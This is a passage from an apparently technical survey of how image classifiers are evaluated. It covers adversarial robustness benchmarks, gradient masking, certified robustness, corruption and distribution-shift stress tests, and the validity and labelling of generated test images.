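Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that misclassified 89.4 percent of FGSM examples. Training on such examples cut the error rate to 17.9 percent, while training on images with random noise of the same size left it between 86 and 91 percent. Mądry and colleagues reached 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD, a stronger attack.

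### Why early tests overstated robustness

When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or the attack may be weak. A common reason for weak attacks is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but following the gradient no longer finds them.

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 20 changes no labels, so its adversarial examples stay exactly the same. But if the correct logit was 10 above the next one, it is now 200 above, and the runner-up's softmax score is about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. It fails to find the adversarial examples, which makes the classifier seem perfectly robust.

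*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were almost all zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

Masking can also come from a step with no usable derivative, from randomness, or from a long loop of computation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one major conference and found that seven relied on masking. When computing the gradient, they replaced steps without a derivative with smooth approximations and averaged over the random choices. These attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47 percent accuracy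 under attack.

A tester should suspect masking if one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, if attacks without access to the gradient beat those with it, or if accuracy stays above zero when $\epsilon$ is large enough to turn any image into any other. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all these checks and still depend on masking.

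### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, which leaves no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a variant of

$$\frac{u_{\text{rival}} - u_{\text{correct}}}{u_{(1)} - u_{(3)}},$$

where $u_{\text{correct}}$ is the logit of the correct class, $u_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest logit of any other class, and $u_{(1)}$ and $u_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying all the logits by 20 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick described above no longer works. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of the image.

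Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percent for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, to which researchers can add attacks designed for a particular defence.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers using AutoAttack with fixed limits, such as $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop that runs on each input, because no standard attack is reliable against them (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). This may exclude some good defences, but it makes the remaining scores easier to trust.

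The choice of attack still matters for recent models, though less than it did. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust ImageNet classifier that scores 46.5 percent under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2 percent under AutoAttack. The strongest of the paper's four models scores 63.9 percent under PGD and 62.3 percent under AutoAttack.

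### Current results

The table shows the most robust model on each RobustBench leaderboard, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data | Allowed change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
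| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four models date from 2024, as do the newest entries on RobustBench. Their accuracy under attack is far higher than the 46 percent reached in 2017, but an attacker who knows the weights of the best CIFAR-10 model can still make it misclassify a quarter of the test images.

Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these images than standard models with the same architecture.

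OpenAI's CLIP, a multimodal model, measures how well an image matches text. It can therefore classify a photograph by comparing it with the name of each class. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, report that one version of CLIP fell from 76.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet to zero under changes of 4/255. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the beginning on a huge collection of web images. It scored 74.8 percent on unaltered images and 60.0 percent under attack. They used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so accuracy might be lower under the full test.

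*CLIPure* (2025) reports even higher robust accuracy, 72.6 percent on ImageNet and 91.1 percent on CIFAR-10, under the same limits as the leaderboards. The method tries to remove the adversarial change from CLIP's internal representation of the image before classifying it. These figures may not be comparable with the leaderboards' because RobustBench's rules could exclude this clean-up step.

General-purpose chatbots are vulnerable too. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude described an altered photograph of a pizza as a picture of elephants. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that adversarial training helped such systems only when the part that processes images was already robust. It made an ordinary model worse at describing images and answering questions about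 them, with or without an attack.

### Certificates

Even when AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, one may still exist. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee of robustness, but for a modified classifier. This smoothed classifier $g$ makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common label.

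A small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the label of $g$ stays the same for every change within a certain $\ell_2$ radius, a result that *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) restates. *Position* (2025) gives the radius as

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\right),$$

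where $\underline{p_A}$ is a lower confidence bound on the share of votes for the leading class, $\overline{p_B}$ is an upper bound for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$ and the two bounds are 0.90 and 0.10. The inverse function gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

$$r = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64.$$

A change of this size, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, moves each value by less than half a level on the scale of 0 to 255. A change of 4/255 to every value has an $\ell_2$ size of about 6.1, so the certificate does not cover most of the changes that the ImageNet leaderboard allows.

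The guarantee depends on sampling. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1 percent chance that the bounds are wrong. With those settings and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius can't exceed about 1.6 even if the classifier gives all 10,000 copies the same label. Running the classifier so many times also makes the method slow, although *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy.

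A certificate covers every change within the radius, while a failed attack rules out only the changes tested. For any one classifier, attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound. A certificate guarantees only that the predicted label won't change, so an image that $g$ misclassifies can also have a large radius.

### Does this matter without an attacker?

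Attackers have a reason to search for worst-case changes against face recognition and malware detection systems, but usually not against a hospital's X-ray classifier. Dust, poor light and sensor noise don't follow the network's gradient, and a random change had almost no effect in the linear example. A robust accuracy of 62 percent therefore doesn't mean that the classifier will get 38 percent of images wrong in normal use. If nobody will attack the system, robustness is probably not worth losing 8.5 points of ordinary accuracy.

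The argument for running the test anyway is that it can reveal what the classifier relies on. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing facade, because they perform well on natural images but fail on unusual ones. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues supports a more specific version of this view, that the faint patterns carry real information about the class, so an ordinary classifier can use them even when no attacker is present.

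People can't see these patterns, so they can't check whether the patterns are related to the disease or the animal. Some might come from a scanner or from image compression, and could disappear at a new site even though the images look the same. The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues makes this plausible, because their network could identify the hospital from most parts of an image. But they did not test whether people could see the clues it used.

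An attack doesn't identify the pattern it exploits, if it exploits one at all, or show whether that pattern will change when the classifier is used. A good result also covers only changes within the epsilon ball. Moving a cow from grass to sand changes many pixel values by far more than 4/255, so a classifier can be robust to every change in the ball and still rely on the grass. Reznik and colleagues found that even highly robust classifiers often label generated images outside the ball differently from people.

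Worst-case robustness should be a requirement for any system that is likely to be attacked. If attacks are unlikely, a poor worst-case score is a reason to investigate what the classifier relies on, but the decision to use it should depend more on tests with changes that will occur in practice.

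## Stress tests on corrupted, shifted and regrouped data

A stress test is an evaluation on data that a tester has chosen or altered to expose a particular weakness. The changes are ones that could occur in use, such as blur, a new camera or a different mix of patients. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds:

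- Stratified tests divide an ordinary test set by some property, such as the patient's skin type, and compare accuracy across the groups.
- Shifted tests measure average accuracy on data from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs or X-rays from another hospital.
- Contrastive tests alter individual inputs, for instance by adding glasses to a face, and compare the classifier's outputs before and after.

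### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Training starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order. Both depend on the seed, an arbitrary number that starts the random-number generator.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, varying only the random start of its final training stage. They tested all the copies on strongly corrupted ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set of images of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

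| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies perform practically the same on ordinary images, but the spread between them is about 20 times larger on pixelated ones. Choosing the copy with the best held-out accuracy would not have helped, because that accuracy had no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the corruptions. The average drop is still the bigger problem here. Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points, and even a good seed would recover only a few of them.

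The same thing happened with language models. In one experiment, 100 models each identified which person a pronoun referred to with between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accuracy. The correlation between a model's answers and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Some models therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others that were about equally accurate.

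The evidence from medical images is more limited. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The smaller number of images from that camera (287 against 3,712) did not explain the larger variation. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy within skin types, but for most skin types the variation could have been due to chance.

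### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers with about the same held-out performance. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed then determine which one the developer gets, because the data and the loss are not enough to determine it.

A standard epidemic model illustrates the idea. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 per day both when $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ and when $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$. Early case counts therefore can't distinguish the two versions, but the first predicts that about 23 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40 percent.

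Underspecification differs from the case in which using the wrong feature improves held-out accuracy. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. If a mark reflects information that the photograph lacks, such as the patient's history, the classifier with the best held-out accuracy has to use the mark. Retraining with another seed won't fix this, and the developer needs different data.

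When a model is underspecified, a better classifier may be available without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. D'Amour and colleagues found that a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records relied partly on the time of day. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time stamps did equally well on held-out data. But the developer has to know what to remove or test for, and performance on one stress test is often a poor predictor of performance on another.

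A stress test result applies only to the trained network that was tested, not to every network with the same architecture or training code. If a developer retrains the network, even on the same data, the new version needs its own tests.

### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

The corrupted images in the seed experiment came from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It contains 75 altered versions of each ImageNet validation image, made by applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation and JPEG compression).

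Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a classifier with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

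A classifier can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on all images. To separate this from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative version, which subtracts the error rate on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

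Suppose a classifier's error rates at five levels of fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. The classifier's corruption error is 250/350, or 71 percent, because it makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet does. If their error rates on clean images are 24 and 44 percent, the relative corruption error is 130/130, or 100 percent, because fog raises both classifiers' error rates by an average of 26 percentage points.

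The original results were similar. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent and the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative score got slightly worse, so the classifiers had become more accurate without getting better at coping with corruption.

Those networks are now outdated. BiT, from 2019, already lost much less to pixelation and blur than ResNet-50 did, as the table above shows. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the test corruptions, but a newer model trained on a huge collection of web images has probably seen many blurred and compressed pictures. A good score then shows that the model can handle these corruptions, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

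A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures the stability of a classifier's predictions. It turns each image into a short sequence, for example by shifting the picture sideways one pixel per frame, and counts how often the label changes between frames. This is closer to the problem in the Tempe crash than per-image accuracy is, because the software in that crash discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when the label changed.

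### Collecting the test set again

Synthetic corruptions are easy to control, but testers can also collect new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to replicate ImageNet's collection process as closely as possible. They returned to Flickr, the photo site that had supplied ImageNet, for pictures from a similar period and had crowdworkers check them under the original instructions. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, contains 10,000 images.

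Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on a new test set for ImageNet. The best classifier fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. On a new test set for CIFAR-10, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy on the new test set. The first was chance, but sampling error was too small to explain the drop, since 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. The second was that researchers might have tuned their networks to the old test set over the years. In that case, the newest networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation was that the new images differed from the old ones. When Recht and colleagues kept only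 the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

A small difference in how people selected the photographs therefore lowered accuracy by more than ten points. A hospital or a car maker can't expect its own images to match a developer's test set even that closely. ObjectNet differs more from ImageNet by design, and ResNet-50 classified only about a quarter of ObjectNet's images correctly.

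### Real sites and groups

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the shift arises from the application itself. One contains 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and another has tissue samples from five hospitals. They call each camera, hospital or region a domain $d$ with its own distribution $P_d$, and write the training data as a mixture,

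$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d,$$

where $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is the share of domain $d$. The test data have different shares. If the test domains had a share of zero in training, as with a new hospital, the question is how well the classifier does on average in places it has never seen. If every domain was present in training, the usual measure is accuracy on the worst one.

In the satellite data, a classifier that identifies land use was 55.3 percent accurate in the Americas and 32.8 percent in Africa.

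WILDS includes only datasets with a large drop in performance, so it does not show how often real shifts reduce performance. Koh and colleagues also examined datasets in which accuracy held up, including ones for object recognition for driving across locations and for classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative across product categories. They warn that robustness to synthetic changes need not carry over to real ones. For example, one method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently made it worse on satellite images.

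### When changes occur together

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, so its results don't determine how accurate a classifier will be when corruptions combine, as when a car's camera produces images that are both blurred and too bright. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate on blurred images and 80 percent accurate on overly bright ones. If the two corruptions cause errors independently, its accuracy under both should be $0.9 \times 0.8$, or 72 percent. If blur causes errors only on images that the classifier would also get wrong when they are too bright, accuracy could stay at 80 percent. If brightness washes out the faint edges that blur leaves, accuracy could be far below 72 percent.

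Testing every combination of alterations soon takes a lot of computation, because each combination requires a run through the whole test set. Three alterations at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give $6^3 = 216$ combinations, and a fourth alteration raises this to 1,296.

Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, measure the simpler combinations and predict the rest:

1. The tester chooses the alterations and their levels, for instance brightness, zoom and motion blur for handwritten digits.
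2. The program runs all tests with at most two alterations. Of the 216 combinations, these make up 91. It stops a test early once successive batches of images give almost the same accuracy.
3. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from the levels whether the classifier will be right.
4. The forest estimates accuracy for the remaining 125 combinations, and the tester can ask about any region, such as "blur above level 2 and brightness at level 5".

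Across four image tasks and one language task, the method estimated average accuracy over groups of combinations with an error of less than 7 percent, while running the classifier 60 to 80 percent fewer times. More than 90 percent of the estimates for single combinations were within 0.1 of the true accuracy, although this figure includes combinations the forest was trained on.

The forest predicts least well when all three alterations are at level 3 or above, where its error reached 0.109, because its training data included no such cases. This weakness is partly due to the method. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy lower than the lowest measured for any pair of alterations. If three strong alterations together are worse than any two, the forest will overestimate accuracy in the cases that matter most for safety. Arif and colleagues suggest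 running some of the three-way tests when this seems likely, and adding them improved the predictions.

A tester who mainly wants to find failures doesn't need an estimate for every combination. But the largest drops in accuracy tend to come from images so degraded that we learn little from a failure. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for combinations that lower accuracy a lot but change the images only a little. A combination that lowers accuracy by 30 points with an image similarity of 0.8 is better on both counts than one that lowers it by 25 points with a similarity of 0.7, so the program can discard the second. The combinations that no other beats in this way form the Pareto front.

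TESTNAV searches for the front with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 110 random combinations, then repeatedly recombines and mutates their severity levels, tests the new combinations and keeps those that are hardest to beat, favouring variety.

The researchers also tested all 1,296 combinations of noise, blur, brightness and pixelation on a classifier for small ImageNet images, so they knew the true front. Of its 27 members, 18 combined at least two corruptions, and with a different measure of similarity, 23 of 27 did. Testing each corruption alone would have missed most of these failures.

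The case for the search algorithm itself is weaker. TESTNAV found the complete front up to 2.15 times sooner than rival methods that also found all of it, but it had to try 35.8 to 89.3 percent of the combinations, and the upper end saves little over trying them all. It was the most efficient method in both image comparisons, but a simpler search did better in five of the six comparisons on text and computer code. The researchers also tuned its settings on the same benchmarks, so the results may overstate its performance.

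### Does ordinary accuracy already predict the outcome?

Stress tests might seem redundant if the classifiers that do best on ordinary test images also do best under shift. The main evidence that they do comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. With the axes suitably rescaled, the points often fell close to a straight line, which accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98.4 percent on the WILDS satellite images. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

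A simple model shows how this can happen. Let images of two classes, $y = \pm 1$, be Gaussian around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ of length 1 then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. The new accuracy is

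$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu + \beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}\right).$$

With thousands of pixel values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero and

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}).$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 95 percent accuracy falls to about 88 percent and one with 80 percent falls to about 72 percent, so their ranking stays the same.

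This argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. A shift that removes a spurious feature doesn't meet this condition, because training has aligned the weights with that feature.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this correlation. Models that were 95 percent accurate on tissue samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent accuracy, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent at a new hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Heavy use of altered training images reduced the spread but did not remove it. For CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, the line explained only 44 percent of the variation.

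*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower accuracy under shift when the training data are noisy and contain many nuisance features, which have no real bearing on the label. The paper also proves that these conditions can produce a large error on shifted data for a linear classifier.

The line and the seed experiment are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies differed by tens of points, so a spread of two or three points between copies trained with different seeds would barely show. But a developer often has to choose between finished models with nearly equal accuracy, for which the line predicts nearly the same result.

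Even if classifiers' accuracy on new data rises in a perfect line with their ordinary accuracy, finding that line takes labelled examples of the new data. Nobody could have known that accuracy would fall by 11 points on ImageNetV2 until Recht and colleagues had collected and labelled it, and a safety decision depends on the level of accuracy as well as the ranking. For everyday photographs, picking the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy is a reasonable way to get the most robust one. The tissue results make that choice risky for a new hospital, so the buyer needs labelled images from the hospital itself.

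## When a generated test is valid and its right answer known

Labelled photographs are expensive to collect. A generative model can produce thousands of new images overnight, but nobody has labelled them. If a classifier outputs "castle" for a generated picture, a tester can call this a failure only after establishing that the picture shows something else. Software engineers call the source of the right answer a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

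Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, write the correct label of an image $x$ as $O(x)$. A test fails if $f(x) \neq O(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's label. Nobody has a program that computes $O$; if one existed, there would be no need to train $f$. People can label a few hundred images, but rarely a million.

### Carrying a known label over

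The usual solution is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's outputs for related inputs should compare. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed testing with such rules in 1998, long before deep classifiers were common. For an image classifier it works like this:

1. Take a source image with a known label that the classifier gets right.
2. Alter it in a way that should not change the correct label, for example by making it slightly darker.
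3. Run the classifier on the altered image, and report a failure if the label has changed.

A tester defines the relation once, and it can then serve as the oracle for any number of generated tests (*From Untestable to Testable*, 2026). The relation can work even without a known label, since two different answers for the same object can't both be right. But a classifier that calls a cow a camel in both pictures would pass, so testers prefer source images that the classifier gets right. A relation can also require the label to change, as when someone edits a tumour out of a scan.

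The corruption benchmarks and the pixel attacks described earlier both rely on this idea. In the notation of Dunn and colleagues, an alteration $t$ with settings $p$ turns $x$ into $t(x,p)$, and a similarity constraint limits $p$ so that

$$O(t(x,p)) = O(x).$$

If the constraint is too loose, this equation is false for some images and the tester reports false failures. If it is too tight, the test can't find many of the classifier's faults.

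To show what tight constraints miss, Dunn and colleagues trained a classifier to tell palaces from castles by the sky, which was clear for palaces and cloudy for castles. A barely visible pixel change cannot bring clouds into a clear sky, and artificial fog covers the building as well. They therefore altered the internal activations of a GAN as it generated each picture, until the classifier changed its answer. The sky became visibly cloudier in 67 percent of the tests that started from a palace and visibly clearer in 73 percent of those that started from a castle. For seven other planted faults, the share of tests that showed the expected change ranged from 9 to 94 percent. A pixel attack would have exposed none of these faults. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the researchers judged the pictures themselves and knew which fault to look for.

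The wider search made the labels less reliable. In earlier experiments with the same method, people judged that about 80 percent of the altered images still had their original label. Dunn and colleagues consider this rate high enough to reveal faults, which is true if someone checks the images, but it is too low for measuring how often a classifier fails.

### Four properties of a generated image

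Discussions of test quality often confuse four properties. An image is realistic if it could pass for a real photograph or handwriting. It lies within the training distribution if similar images were reasonably likely to appear in the training data. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an image as valid if a human expert recognises it as part of the classifier's domain and can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. An altered image is label-preserving if its correct label is the same as the source image's.

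| Altered image | Realistic | Within training distribution | Valid | Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 that is now halfway to a 9 | Yes | Rare | Disputed | Undecidable |
| A crude but recognisable palace with clouds added | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An ultrasound scan with an implant added | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A 3 that 20 changed pixels have turned into a 5 | Roughly | Uncertain | Yes | No |

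Nobody can confidently label the digit between 4 and 9, so it is invalid under the definition above. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, put such images in a separate group and call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero of being correct. The right answer for this digit might then be "4 or 9, equally likely", and scores of 0.48 and 0.52 would be acceptable. A score of 0.99 for either would be a mistake, but an ordinary accuracy test cannot record it. Low confidence does not reliably indicate ambiguity. Among the 300 MNIST test images on which a standard classifier was least certain, Weiss and colleagues found only 18 that might be ambiguous to a person.

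For a generated image to be a valid test, people must agree on what it shows, but it need not look real. Dunn and colleagues argue that if a classifier recognises an odd-looking palace but changes its answer to "castle" when clouds appear, something is wrong with how it decides. Generated images don't always show what they are meant to. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), a majority of five judges rejected an average of 53 out of 192 generated images before anyone had altered them, because they did not match the intended label.

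Weiss and colleagues give the example of a medical scan that shows an implant. Few training scans contain one, so a network might mistake it for a sign of cancer, but an experienced doctor would not. A hospital should therefore test its network on such scans. Some researchers, however, call every image outside the training distribution "invalid", even if its class is obvious, and a tester who filters on that basis will discard these scans.

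### When small pixel changes alter the right answer

The example of the 3 that becomes a 5 comes from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for small changes that alter the correct label but not the classifier's prediction, the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example.

For each of 100 MNIST digits, the researchers' program found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled both altered and untouched digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.4, 37 percent of the program's alterations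 and 88 percent of those made by hand succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues tried these images on a classifier whose designers had proved that, for at least 87 percent of test images, no change of up to 0.4 would change its output from the original label. It kept the original label on 96 percent of the program's images but agreed with people on only 63 percent of them. It agreed with people on 12 percent of the hand-made images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change to the image has made that label wrong.

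Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the images where the program succeeded at the same limit, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 51 percent of the time, while those of five robust networks matched between 8 and 27 percent of the time. A metamorphic test would count all these mistakes as passes.

A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 that the CIFAR-10 leaderboard allows. For photographs, the smallest figure Tramèr and colleagues cite is 16/255, at which a cat can be made to look like a shower-curtain print. The leaderboards' assumption that the correct label stays the same is therefore probably sound for most images, but it becomes less reliable as researchers aim for robustness to larger changes.

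They also prove that finding a distance measure that perfectly separates the classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. A similarity constraint can make label changes rarer, but in general it can't rule them out without also excluding harmless changes.

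### A variational autoencoder as a filter

Since people can't inspect every generated image, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, use a VAE to reject bad ones automatically. They train it on the same images as the classifier, so it should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Its decoder outputs a mean $\hat\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ for each pixel value $x_i$. The score is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image, known as the reconstruction probability. For a Gaussian decoder, its logarithm is

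$$\log p(x|z) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[\frac{(x_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2} + \log\left(2\pi\hat\sigma_i^2\right)\right].$$

This is the quantity inside the reconstruction term of the ELBO, used here to judge a single image. Images that score below a threshold count as invalid. To set the threshold, Dola and colleagues score the ordinary test set together with an unrelated dataset, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. They choose the value with the best F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The F-measure reached 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN, the collection of house-number photographs.

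They applied the filter to the output of three test generators, and it rejected 42 percent of the tests on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. They also added the reconstruction probability to another generator's search objective, so that it searched for misclassified images similar to the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN, though they used the same VAE to judge validity.

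The share of images rejected as invalid depended on the filter. The VAE rejected between 36 and 46 percent of the images that a generator called DLFuzz produced for three of the four MNIST classifiers, and under 1 percent of those it produced for the fourth. A filter based on another generative model, PixelCNN++, rejected all the DLFuzz images.

The formula helps explain such disagreements. MNIST backgrounds are always black, so a decoder can learn to predict them with a very small standard deviation. Suppose it predicts 0 for each of 600 background pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a generator adds a faint grey of 0.05. A person would still read the digit easily, but each pixel lowers the log-probability by $(0.05/0.02)^2/2$, or about 3, and together they lower it by nearly 1,900.

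A generative model can also make the opposite error, giving high likelihoods to images unlike those it was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) warns against relying on likelihood alone to tell the two apart, because the models seem to capture low-level statistics and not meaning. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) confirms the problem for VAEs. A VAE trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave spuriously high likelihoods to images of house numbers and reconstructed them surprisingly well. Dola and colleagues knew of the problem and chose datasets where they expected it not to occur.

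### What people say about generated tests

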